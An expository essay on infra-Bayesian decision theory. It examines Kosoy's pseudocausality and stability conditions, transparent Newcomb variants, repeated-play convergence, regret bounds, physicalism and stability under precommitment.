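| Problem | Appel, 2021 | Appel, 2020, and Kosoy, 2025 | *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* (Kosoy's "stable") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-coordination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full-dependent, noisy predictor | No | Yes | Yes |
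| Empty-dependent, perfect predictor | No | No | Yes |
| Full-dependent, perfect predictor | No | No | No |

The conditions get weaker from left to right, so a problem that satisfies one also satisfies those to its right.

Readers are most likely to misjudge the empty-dependent game. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* names the full-dependent game with a perfect predictor as its only example that violates "pseudocausality". Someone who takes the word in its 2020 sense will wrongly conclude that the empty-dependent game satisfies the support condition.

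Theorems are easy to misapply for the same reason. That work's main result, on repeated games, requires only stability, so it covers more problems than a reader of the 2020 definition would expect. Appel's 2020 theorem on translating beliefs into environments with Nirvana requires the stronger condition. Applying that translation to the empty-dependent game adds "full, two-box, $1,001,000" to the beliefs about always two-boxing, which changes the agent's beliefs but not its choice.

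Kosoy also praises pseudocausality for not depending on the loss function. The support condition doesn't depend on it, but the condition that the other work calls pseudocausality does. The shared name may even make it harder to notice that Kosoy got the direction of the implication wrong, because "Any stable problem is pseudocausal" is true in the other work's vocabulary, where the two terms mean the same thing.

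### Adding a constant to the loss

Stability does not guarantee a good choice in a single game. The self-coordination problem is pseudocausal and therefore stable, but the disambiguative agent presses button C when it could do better by always pressing A. Kosoy proved that in any stable problem the agent agrees with functional decision theory once the game is repeated often enough. In a single game, adding a constant to the loss of every outcome can change the agent's choice, even though it should not matter.

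If the agent adds a constant c to every loss in a known game, the new score D_c(π) satisfies

D_c(π) − c = max over σ of { Σ P_σ(h)L(h) − c × P_σ(h ∉ C(π)) }

where the sum again runs over the histories compatible with π. The last term is the constant times the agent's chance of refuting the prediction σ. It is zero for the correct prediction and reduces the weight of every wrong prediction that the agent might expose.

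In the self-coordination problem, let $4 have a loss of 0, $3 a loss of 0.25 and $0 a loss of 1. The worst wrong prediction about a policy of always pressing A costs the agent everything on one side of the coin and is refuted on the other. The scores are then:

| Constant added | Always press A | Always press C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | A |
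| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | A |

Always pressing B scores the same as always pressing A. When the constant is 1 or more, the agent values always pressing A correctly, and the gap between the two policies stays at its true size of 0.25.

Kosoy gives a similar problem based on the prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent then cooperates or defects. The opponent's move is the one Omega predicts the agent itself would have made had the coin landed the other way. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects whichever way the coin lands, because defecting pays more against either move, and so gets $1.

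Like self-coordination, the problem is pseudocausal. If the loss falls linearly from 1 for $0 to 0 for $4, always cooperating has a true expected loss of 0.25. Its score is 0.5, because Omega might wrongly expect the agent to defect on one side. Cooperating on one side and defecting on the other also scores 0.5, although it pays only $2 on average. Always defecting scores 0.75, so the agent is indifferent between the first two policies. Any positive constant breaks the tie in favour of always cooperating.

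In the noisy full-dependent game, "one-box on full, two-box on empty" ties with always two-boxing, and any positive constant likewise breaks the tie in favour of the better policy.

Adding a large constant does not always help, and it can be disastrous if the agent's belief does not leave its choice fully open. Suppose launching nuclear weapons has a loss of 1 and refraining has a loss of 0.1. B contains two distributions and everything derived from them. In one, the agent certainly refrains. In the other, it launches with probability 90% and otherwise refrains. Launching scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and refraining scores 0.1, so the agent refrains.

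Adding a constant c to every loss changes the score of launching to 0.9 × (1 + c) and the score of refraining to 0.1 + c, so launching has the lower score whenever c is above 8. No distribution in B makes launching certain, so its score leaves out at least 10% of any added loss as a contradiction. With a large enough constant, the agent chooses the policy whose highest probability under B is lowest, whatever the consequences. This cannot happen if B comes from a known game, because P_π then makes each policy π certain.

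### The idealised theory

Kosoy also considers what happens as the constant grows without limit, and calls the result Idealized Disambiguative Decision Theory. In a known game, a wrong prediction with any chance of exposure eventually drops out of the maximum. Only the distributions that fit the policy completely are left:

I(π) = max { F(σ) : supp(P_σ) ⊆ C(π) }

The agent minimises I(π). Adding a constant to every loss now raises every score by the same amount, so the constant no longer affects the choice. In known games, this ranks policies the same way as giving Nirvana infinite utility would.

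For this version, stability is exactly the right condition. Let F* be the lowest value of F, the loss of an optimal policy. Since P_π always fits π, I(π) ≥ F(π) ≥ F*.

1. Suppose the game is stable and π* is the policy that passes the test. Every distribution that fits π* belongs to an optimal policy, so I(π*) = F*. No policy can have a lower score, so the idealised agent may choose π*.
2. Any other policy it might choose also has I(π) = F*. Since F(π) cannot exceed I(π), that policy is optimal too.
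3. Conversely, suppose some policy π has I(π) = F*. Then π is optimal, and so is every policy whose distribution fits it. This is the definition of stability.

The idealised agent therefore always chooses an optimal policy in a stable game, even if it plays only once. It may still undervalue some optimal policies, as it undervalues staying when it can leave the full-dependent game with $1,000,000. In a pseudocausal game, it undervalues none of them, because every optimal policy passes the test. In an unstable game, no policy has a score as low as F*, so the agent always expects to do worse than it could.

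Kosoy nonetheless rejects the idealised theory as a basis for learning, because its scores depend discontinuously on probabilities, as they do with an infinite Nirvana reward. In the noisy full-dependent game, the predictor has a chance ε of filling the box for someone who would two-box on seeing it full. The idealised agent gives "one-box on full, two-box on empty" a loss of about 0.001 if ε is one in a million, and about 0.999 if ε is zero. Even if ε is one in a million, 1,000 games with a two-boxer would have only a 0.1% chance of producing a full box. An agent could therefore hardly learn from observation whether ε is zero, although its evaluation of the policy depends almost entirely on this.

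With a finite constant, the score changes continuously with ε, but no single constant is large enough for every error rate. To value this policy correctly, the agent needs a constant of about 99 if ε is 1% and about 998,000 if ε is one in a million.

Kosoy relates the idealised theory to surmeasures, Appel's device for tracking infinitesimal probabilities. The two differ when ε is exactly zero. A surmeasure can still mark the full box as possible, which lets the agent dismiss the wrong prediction. The idealised agent considers only the probabilities, so the empty box still counts against one-boxing.

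## Repeated problems and learning

Even in a stable problem, an agent that plays only once can misjudge its policies. If it has a 1% chance of exposing a false prediction, that prediction loses only 1% of its weight in the worst case, and so may still look worse than the correct one. Over many rounds, the chance of exposure grows. With a 1% chance in each of 100 rounds, the agent would have a 63% chance of exposing, at least once, a predictor who was wrong about it every time.

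### A model of repeated play

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* models repeated play with a hidden state that changes after each action. The state consists of a predicted policy for the current round and the observations made so far in that round. A round goes as follows:

1. At the start, the predicted policy can be any policy. The model gives no probabilities for the different predictions.
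2. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the rules of the game for the predicted policy give the probabilities of the next observation.
3. If the agent acts differently, there is no next state. The probability of that branch disappears, which represents a contradiction.
4. When the round ends, the predicted policy becomes completely open again and a new round begins.

The agent's plan for the whole run can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Its loss is either the average over all rounds or a discounted sum, in which round k (counting from zero) has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ.

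A contradiction removes the entire history, so if the agent exposes a false prediction in round 80, the losses from the first 79 rounds no longer count. Murphy, the imagined adversary who picks the worst case, can choose a new prediction for every round, but each false one risks a contradiction that would cancel the losses from the whole run.

### The noisy transparent game over many rounds

The loss is 0 for a payoff of $1,001,000, 1/1001 for $1,000,000 and 1000/1001 for $1,000. In a single round of the noisy full-dependent game with an error rate ε of 1%, "one-box on full, two-box on empty" has the same worst-case loss as always two-boxing, 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. The first policy does worst when the predictor wrongly predicts that the agent will always two-box, because the agent can show that the prediction is wrong only if the box is full by mistake.

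The tie disappears over two rounds. If the prediction is wrong both times, the one-boxer's expected loss is 0.99² × 0.999, or about 0.979. Always two-boxing never contradicts the prediction that the agent will always two-box, so its average loss stays at 0.989. Two rounds are therefore enough for the agent to prefer one-boxing, the better policy.

Its estimate of that policy's loss is still far too high, since the true figure is about 0.001. It also improves more slowly than the chance of escaping exposure shrinks, because Murphy does not have to mispredict every round. If k of the n predictions are false, the one-boxer's score is

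0.99ᵏ × [k × 1000/1001 + (n − k) × 1/1001] / n

The first factor is the chance that the agent exposes none of the false predictions, and the second is its average loss in that case. The table shows the number of false predictions that maximizes the score. The figures for ten or more rounds are unpublished calculations from the model.

| Rounds | False predictions in the worst case | Score for one-boxing on full |
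|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 |
| 98,901 or more | 0 | 0.001 |

Each false prediction adds a bad round but lowers the probability of the whole history by 1%. Murphy therefore stops at about 99 false predictions, which make up a smaller share of a longer run. For runs of a few hundred to a few thousand rounds, the score is roughly 37 divided by the number of rounds. In very long runs, the small losses from the good rounds add up to so much that Murphy no longer risks even one false prediction.

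The slow improvement matters if the agent has another option. Suppose it can take $500,000 and leave at the start of each round, before it sees the boxes. Leaving every time has a loss of about 0.5005. The agent plans to leave in every round unless the run has at least 69 rounds, although staying earns twice as much in any single round.

The fewer mistakes the predictor makes, the more rounds the agent needs before the score becomes exact. It takes 999 × (1 − ε)/ε rounds, which is about a billion if ε is one in a million. With a perfect predictor, the agent never exposes a false prediction, so the score stays at 0.999 however long the run is.

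Discounting has a similar effect. Murphy puts the false predictions in the earliest rounds, which carry the most weight. With infinitely many rounds, the score is about 0.25 for γ = 0.99, 0.035 for γ = 0.999 and 0.004 for γ = 0.9999.

### Two convergence theorems

The main theorem in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* covers any stable problem with rounds of a fixed length, finitely many possible observations and losses between 0 and 1. Let L* be the lowest expected loss in one round when predictions are correct. As γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the repeated model approaches L*. If a family of policies approaches the best possible score in the model, its actual loss in the game also approaches L*.

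The proof has the agent play the same policy π* in every round, where π* is an optimal policy that passes the stability test.

1. If a false prediction raises the expected loss of π* above L*, stability ensures that π* has some chance of contradicting it. At most a fraction a of the probability then remains, with a below 1. There are finitely many cases to consider, so a single value of a covers them all.
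2. After m harmful false predictions, at most aᵐ of the probability remains, so the expected loss is at most aᵐ.
3. The expected loss is also at most 1 − γᵐ + γᵐL*. This is what it would be if the m bad rounds came first and each had the maximum loss of 1.
4. If m is large, the bound in step 2 is close to zero. If m is small, the bound in step 3 is close to L* once γ is close to 1. Murphy therefore gains nothing in the limit, whatever m is.

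Kosoy's theorem, also from 2025, concerns a game repeated n times, with the loss averaged over the rounds. For every stable problem, there is a number N such that disambiguative and functional decision theory agree whenever n is at least N. The agent sees the full outcome of each round before the next one begins. Kosoy believes that the theorem also holds if the agent sees only part of each outcome, but has not published a proof.

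This is a stronger kind of conclusion, because it gives agreement after finitely many rounds and not just in the limit. A short calculation shows how this can happen when a correct prediction always leads to the same loss L*. Suppose a false prediction leaves a fraction a of the probability and adds h to the loss of that round. It stops being harmful once a × (L* + h/n) ≤ L*, which means

n ≥ a/(1 − a) × h/L*

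In the noisy transparent game, a/(1 − a) is 99 and h/L* is 999, which gives the 98,901 rounds in the table.

The formula breaks down if L* is zero, and exact agreement can then fail. In the self-coordination problem, always pressing A earns $4, a loss of 0, if Omega predicts it correctly. This policy scores 0.5 in one round, 0.25 in two and about 0.167 in three. Always pressing C earns $3 and scores 0.25 for any number of rounds, so the agent rejects always pressing C once there are three rounds.

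But an agent that presses A until the last round, and then presses C if it has won $4 every time, gets the same score as one that always presses A, even though it gives up $1 at the end. This is because its worst case is a false prediction in an earlier round. Losses from earlier rounds have the same effect as adding a constant to every loss, but an agent with no losses so far has nothing for a contradiction to cancel, so it faces the last round as if it were a single game. The mistake costs only $1 over the whole run, so it does not conflict with the theorem about the limit.

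### The self-prisoner's dilemma

Convergence is much faster if the agent has a large chance of exposing a false prediction. In Kosoy's self-prisoner's dilemma, that chance is one half. Omega flips a coin, and the agent plays against the move it would have made had the coin landed the other way.

According to Kosoy, causal and evidential decision theorists both defect, whatever they believe about their own policy. The evidential theorist has the same reason to defect as the causal one if its choice on heads is no evidence about what it would do on tails. But if it were certain that it would choose the same way on both, it would expect $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it would cooperate. Kosoy's claim about evidential theory therefore seems to depend on what the theorist believes about itself.

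The disambiguative agent considers whole policies. If it always cooperates but Omega expects it to defect on tails, it gets nothing on heads and exposes the error on tails, so each such prediction removes half the probability. As before, the loss is 0.25 for mutual cooperation and 1 for getting nothing.

| Policy in every round | One round | Two rounds | Three or more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
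| Cooperate on heads, defect on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With two rounds, the agent already prefers always cooperating, and with three, its score for that policy is exactly right. The formula gives the same threshold, because a/(1 − a) is 1 and the extra loss of 0.75 is three times L*.

### Learning which game it is

So far, the agent has known the rules of the game from the start. A learning agent starts with a prior over many hypotheses, and we measure its success by its regret. A policy's regret on a hypothesis is the highest worst-case value any policy could achieve on that hypothesis, minus the policy's own worst-case value. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the regret on every hypothesis in the class approach zero as γ approaches 1.

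Appel proved in 2020 that an agent will learn any learnable class if it starts with a prior that gives every hypothesis in the class positive weight and maximises the worst-case value averaged over that prior. The agent's average regret under its prior is no higher than that of any other learner, including one whose regret goes to zero on every hypothesis, so it must go to zero too. Because every hypothesis has positive weight, the agent's regret on each one must also go to zero.

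In Newcomb's problem, the agent must converge to one-boxing if its prior includes the repeated-play model and the hypothesis class is learnable. Under the same conditions, it must converge to refusing to pay in XOR blackmail. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which game it will face, but its prior must include a hypothesis that describes the game correctly. A class is not learnable if the agent could make an irreversible mistake before learning that it was a mistake.

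Low regret ensures a high reward only if the hypothesis it is measured against guarantees one. In the full-dependent game with a perfect predictor, the repeated-play model guarantees no more than $1,000 per round, so an agent can have zero regret on that model and still never see a full box.

Standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each action from experience, has a different problem in such games. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) call a policy ratifiable if every action it chooses is optimal given that the agent has that policy. They proved that these agents can converge only to ratifiable policies. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases the agent normally cannot converge to one, and therefore does not converge at all.

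One-boxing on a full box is not ratifiable in the transparent game. An agent with that policy finds the box full and would gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes. A learner that occasionally takes both will find that doing so pays more whenever the box is full. It will gradually shift toward two-boxing, and the predictor will then usually leave the box empty. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by comparing the results of whole policies.

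### Exposure that comes too late

The convergence theorems assume that the game stays fixed as the run gets longer or the agent becomes more patient. Their conclusions can fail if false predictions also become harder to expose.

Suppose the predictor's error rate in the noisy transparent game is one divided by the number of rounds, instead of 1%. The agent then has about a 63% chance of exposing a predictor who is wrong every time, however long the run. The agent's score for one-boxing when the box is full stays at about 0.37 instead of falling to 0.001. If the error rate shrinks with the square of the number of rounds, the score rises toward 0.999.

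The timing of exposure also matters if Nirvana is a reward of 1 in every round after the exposure. A reward that starts in round t has a share γᵗ of the total weight. For any fixed t, this share approaches 1 as γ does. But suppose the agent can expose the error only after 10/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 1,000 rounds if γ is 0.99 and 10,000 if γ is 0.999. The reward's share is then at most about 0.005%, however close γ is to 1.

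Any one of these predictors has a fixed date of exposure, so it becomes harmless as the agent grows more patient. But if the agent allows for all of them at once, there is always one whose exposure comes too late. The repeated-play model avoids this problem because each prediction covers a single round of fixed length, so the agent can expose an error only in the round where it occurs. The model also deletes the whole history after a contradiction, so a late exposure counts as much as an early one. Neither feature helps if the chance of exposure shrinks too quickly.

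### Algorithms and their regret

The learnability result shows that the best policy for a suitable prior learns, but it gives no practical way to compute that policy and no rate at which regret falls. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis by Kosoy (2024), took a step toward both for a simpler problem. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms". Each arm has an unknown set of possible distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks one from the set each time. Kosoy gave an algorithm for certain classes of hypotheses and proved an upper bound on its regret relative to the best guaranteed value.

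*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this to a much wider range of problems. A hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations, and nature can choose any distribution in the set, taking earlier rounds into account. If v is the best reward per round that a true hypothesis guarantees, the agent's regret over T rounds is T × v minus its expected total reward in the worst case the hypothesis allows. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each describes only part of what happens. An agent with low regret on all of them gets roughly the highest reward that any of them guarantees, or more.

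Their algorithm alternates between predicting and choosing. It predicts by running an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. A true hypothesis makes money and gains influence when the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the market's reward predictions are too high, which keeps them from becoming too optimistic. The algorithm then chooses actions by weighing the reward it might give up against the information it would gain about which hypotheses are true.

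One application is to robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the current state and each action determines a set of possible distributions over the next state. With the other quantities fixed, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, whereas in the best earlier result it grew as the two-thirds power. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after a million episodes would be 1,000 instead of 10,000. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match the square-root rate.

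These bounds do not yet cover the repeated-play model. In that model, the predicted policy is hidden from the agent and probability disappears after a contradiction, whereas Appel and Kosoy use ordinary probability distributions. The agent could instead treat each policy for a round as a single action and learn by trial and error which works best, but with two actions and ten possible observations it would have 1,024 policies to try. Kosoy thinks this approach misses the point, because an intelligent agent should exploit regularities in the world. Kosoy thinks an algorithm with a good regret bound very likely exists for models like the repeated-play one.

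Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied imprecise hypotheses, which allow several answers, in a pure prediction problem where the learner may also give more than one answer. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, √N or N, up to logarithmic factors, so some classes are much easier to learn than others. In this setting, however, the learner's policy does not influence what it has to predict.

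Experiments have not yet tested learning in Newcomb-like games either. Aryal and colleagues' agent knew the rules of Newcomb's problem from the start. They did test learning in a different game, which has two arms. One arm pays 1 with a probability of 30% and the other with a probability of 70%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learned about the arms in the ordinary way but did not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

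When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior gave a risky world only a 1% chance. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so they do not guarantee that the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

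## Whether problems that break the condition may be set aside

Repeating the full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem does not help a pseudocausal agent if the predictor is perfect. Kosoy answers that nobody should expect an agent to succeed there, so the failure does not count against the theory.

### The argument from uncertainty

Kosoy's argument has four steps:

1. A real agent is never certain which decision problem it faces, so it always has several hypotheses.
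2. If it observes something to which a hypothesis gives probability zero, it should discard that hypothesis and act on the others.
3. A hypothesis therefore cannot guide the agent after an observation that the hypothesis rules out.
4. A problem in which the outcome depends on what the agent would do after such an observation is unfair, and a decision theory need not solve it.

The first step is hard to deny but matters less than it seems. Suppose an agent gives 99% weight to the full-dependent game and 1% to a world with no predictor, in which box B is always full. One-boxing on a full box earns $1,000,000 in both. Always two-boxing earns $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, or $11,000 on average. Two-boxing is the better plan only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure there is no predictor.

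For a pseudocausal agent, the effect of this doubt depends on how the agent represents it:

| Plan | True average | Doubt as a separate hypothesis | Doubt as noise within the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box on full, two-box on empty | $1,000,000 | $10,990 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

If the agent uses separate hypotheses, each with its own worst case, it two-boxes, because the empty box still counts against one-boxing under the first hypothesis and two-boxing earns $1,000 more under the second. If it treats the doubt as a 1% chance of a full box within a single hypothesis, the game becomes the noisy one, where an agent with an infinite reward for refuting the prediction one-boxes. Kosoy's first step could therefore just as well support one-boxing.

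The second step applies only to some plans. An agent that would two-box on seeing a full box has no chance of seeing one in this game. If it sees one anyway, it should conclude that it is playing a different game and take both boxes. But an agent that would one-box is certain to see a full box, so seeing one gives it no reason to doubt that it is playing this game.

The third step fits the empty-dependent game better. The best plan there includes one-boxing on an empty box that never appears. By Kosoy's argument, an agent that did see an empty box should stop believing in the game and take the $1,000. But this game is stable, and Kosoy's theory already picks the best plan. In the full-dependent game, which the theory gets wrong, the best plans earn $1,000,000 whatever they prescribe for the empty box that never appears, so the argument does less to excuse the theory's failure there.

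### Fairness and learning

The fourth step relies on an idea from Yudkowsky's earlier work. A problem could pay only agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but this would not make alphabetical choice rational. Yudkowsky therefore counts a problem as fair only if the outcome depends on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares limit one of their claims of success to problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and only its actual and counterfactual behaviour matters. The full-dependent game passes that test. Kosoy would also require pseudocausality, but allows that a weaker requirement might be enough.

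Any theory can look good if its defenders choose which problems count. For example, a causal decision theorist could call every problem with a predictor unfair. Kosoy has an independent reason for the requirement, which is that agents could not be sure to learn without it. For the sake of learning, Kosoy accepts that an agent facing an excluded problem may wish it had been built to choose differently.

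An invented case shows how learning and planning can conflict. An agent plays the opaque Newcomb problem repeatedly, and a bell may ring before the first round. In world 1, the bell never rings, and Omega fills box B only for agents who would one-box in every round if the bell had rung. In world 2, the bell rings, there is no predictor, and box B is always full.

| Plan if the bell rings | World 1, per round | World 2, per round |
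|---|---|---|
| One-box in every round | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box in every round | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In world 1, the agent takes both boxes because it has heard no bell. No plan does as well as possible in both worlds, and playing longer doesn't narrow the gap. An agent that committed to a plan in advance would one-box after the bell unless it gave world 2 more than 99.9% weight. After a thousand rounds in world 2, it would still give up $1,000 a round for the sake of a world that the bell has ruled out. Kosoy calls this "too updateless".

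The conflict lasts only because Omega considers every later round. If Omega considered only the first 100 rounds after the bell, the agent could one-box for those rounds and two-box afterward. It would lose $100,000 in world 2, which is negligible in a long enough run. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory, suggests that an agent can learn only if such links between branches are limited. In a comment on the essay, Kosoy wrote that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless.

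The full-dependent game has no lasting link if each prediction covers one round. An agent that switched to one-boxing on a full box would find a full box in the next round, so it could discover the best plan by trying them all. Kosoy considers such blind trial and error irrelevant. But a critic who debated the theory with Kosoy online expects learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulties and doesn't regard the transparent game as an edge case.

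Kosoy conjectured in reply that there is "probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there". The bell case suggests what such a theorem might look like, but a theorem that relied on lasting links would not cover the full-dependent game. Kosoy also conceded that a related theory gives the right answer in that game.

### When the agent is part of the world

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) drops the sharp division between agent and environment. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world runs. A predictor who simulates the agent also runs the agent's program.

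Let y be a complete list of what every program outputs, and let α be the set of such lists, including y, that are consistent with the facts about computations that the physical world reveals. If every list in α gives a program the same output, the world in effect runs that program. Let G_y(h) be the action that the agent's program outputs after the history h, according to y.

To evaluate a policy π, the agent could consider only cases in which G_y(h) = π(h) for every h, as updateless decision theory suggests. Kosoy and Appel reject this rule because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and an agent cannot learn unless it trusts its memory. Their alternative requires G_y(h) = π(h) only if h meets two conditions:

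- If h records that the agent took action a after an earlier history g, then G_y′(g) = a for every y′ in α. In other words, the world runs the agent's program at each earlier decision, and the program chooses the recorded action.
- Some complete history that begins with h is consistent with y. This means, roughly, that the agent's computer is working correctly.

This rule replaces pseudocausality as the fairness condition. An outcome may depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises, if the agent's earlier decisions in that history are real. In the full-dependent game, the agent decides nothing in a round before it sees the box, so the outcome may depend on what it would do with a full box even if the box is empty. According to Kosoy, a physicalist agent one-boxes in a straightforward repeated version of this game.

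Kosoy gives two examples in which the physicalist agent may still do worse than an updateless one:

| Problem | When Omega fills the box | Updateless agent | Physicalist agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent presses button A or B, then plays Newcomb's problem | It would one-box after A and also after B | One-boxes | May two-box |
| The agent sees a green or red light, presses A or B, then plays Newcomb's problem; the light is always red | It would one-box after green and A, or after green and B | One-boxes after green, two-boxes after red | May two-box after either |

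In the first problem, suppose the agent presses A. A history in which it presses B contains a decision that its program did not make, so the first condition fails. The agent regards whoever pressed B as someone else, whose choice it cannot predict. In the second problem, Omega does not need to work out which button the agent would press after a green light. Nothing in the world computes that decision, so the condition fails again. If the agent did remember a green light, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong.

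Both problems violate pseudocausality and stability, as the full-dependent game does. If Kosoy is right about the physicalist agent, the claim that no learner can solve any problem of this kind is false.

Kosoy and Appel call their rule tentative. They have one result in its favour, that the rule ignores what a policy prescribes after actions the policy would not have taken. The original theory also has the odd requirement that the agent prefer, or at least not mind, the universe running more computations. This makes death the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent. Kosoy has since proposed a version without this requirement.

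Kosoy now thinks an agent should stick to its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience. Suppose Omega runs counterfactual mugging repeatedly and replaces the coin with a mathematical fact the agent has not yet worked out. Under Kosoy's learning criterion, the agent won't keep paying if Omega uses the same fact indefinitely, but will if Omega regularly switches to a new one. Kosoy has left the exact conditions for further research.

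### Functional decision theory as the standard

Kosoy's 2025 results use functional decision theory as the standard, although Kosoy has doubts about its counterfactuals. These doubts also apply to pseudocausality itself, because the 2025 definition starts from the distribution P_π that each policy would lead to. The rules of a thought experiment specify P_π, but outside thought experiments somebody has to derive it.

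Supporters of functional decision theory admit this gap. *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that a full specification of the theory needs a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define what it means for an agent to "set" its algorithm's output. In its version of Parfit's hitchhiker, setting the output to "pay" gives a utility of 999, and setting it to "refuse" gives 0. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that the theory may be under-defined but argues that well-defined variants can serve the same purpose.

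Schwarz is more doubtful. An agent evaluating an output it does not give must suppose that a false mathematical statement is true. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would imply both that box B is empty and that it holds a million dollars. The agent would also remain certain of basic axioms that contradict the supposition, so its beliefs would break the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether the theory's advice on other problems should change under this supposition. If it does, the agent might choose an action because a different action would be useful in a different problem.

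### Stability under precommitment

Kosoy replaces this standard with a test of whether an agent would want to bind itself in advance. In a precommitment game, the agent first chooses whether to bind itself to a policy for some underlying problem. If it does, it makes no further decisions; otherwise, it plays the underlying problem as usual. A decision theory is stable under precommitment in such a game if at least one of the policies it ranks best leaves the agent unbound. Unlike the stability of a decision problem, this is a property of a theory in a game. The test avoids the disputed counterfactuals because binding oneself is an ordinary action that each theory can evaluate by its own rules.

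| Theory | Condition that guarantees stability under precommitment | Problem in which the agent insists on binding itself |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | The game is formally causal | XOR blackmail, to refuse |
| Causal | Binding affects only the agent's own decisions and actions | Newcomb's problem, to one-box |
| Idealised disambiguative | The game is pseudocausal | Full-dependent transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, to one-box on full |

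The first two failures are Kosoy's examples, and the third follows from the payoffs of the game. In XOR blackmail, an evidential agent would pay up to $990 to be bound, the difference between the expected losses of payers and refusers. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor who accounts for the binding, a causal agent would pay up to $979,000.

Kosoy corrected the causal result. The first version described the game with distributions that depend on both the actual and the imagined policy, and guaranteed stability if the outcome depended only on things downstream of the agent's decisions. Kosoy then realised that this description makes sense when translating from functional decision theory, but that it is unclear what the actual policy stands for here. The corrected version starts from a causal graph in which one variable is the decision whether to precommit. Kosoy calls a game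 "trivial" if this variable directly affects only the agent's other decisions and the resulting actions, and proves stability for trivial games. Newcomb's problem is not trivial, because the predictor also responds to the precommitment.

To compare the theories on the same games, Kosoy translates evidential and causal games into disambiguative ones. The translation is pseudocausal if the original is a formally causal evidential game or a trivial causal game. In these cases, even the ordinary disambiguative theory is stable under precommitment without repetition. The guarantee of stability for all pseudocausal games applies to the idealised theory, which Kosoy considers incompatible with learning. Kosoy expects a similar result for the ordinary theory in repeated games.

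The new standard does not excuse failure in the full-dependent game. An agent that binds itself to one-box on a full box can count on $1,000,000, because the precommitment is part of the history and rules out the outcomes of unbound policies. Without the precommitment, the agent can count on only $1,000, so it would pay almost $999,000 to be bound. Setting the game aside therefore still depends on the argument about learning.

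### Whether doing well makes a choice rational

Many philosophers reject both standards, because doing well in such problems does not show that a choice is rational. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, the person should not pay, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. But he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

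According to Schwarz, which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay do better, and among people who see a full transparent box, those who take both boxes do better. Functional decision theory may do better over a lifetime if one also counts which situations an agent gets into, which is the measure an engineer would use to design an agent. But the engineer could instead build a causal decision theorist with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying.

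Schwarz also describes a case in which following functional decision theory makes a man's life worse. The man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory ruled out having children, he would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have them. Kosoy's precommitment standard does not require this, because binding himself now could not affect what his father did.

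The precommitment standard, which concerns the policy an agent would want to be held to, is closer to the engineer's measure. As Parfit argued, it can be rational to become someone who will later act irrationally. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* holds that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. One reader called this definition tendentious.

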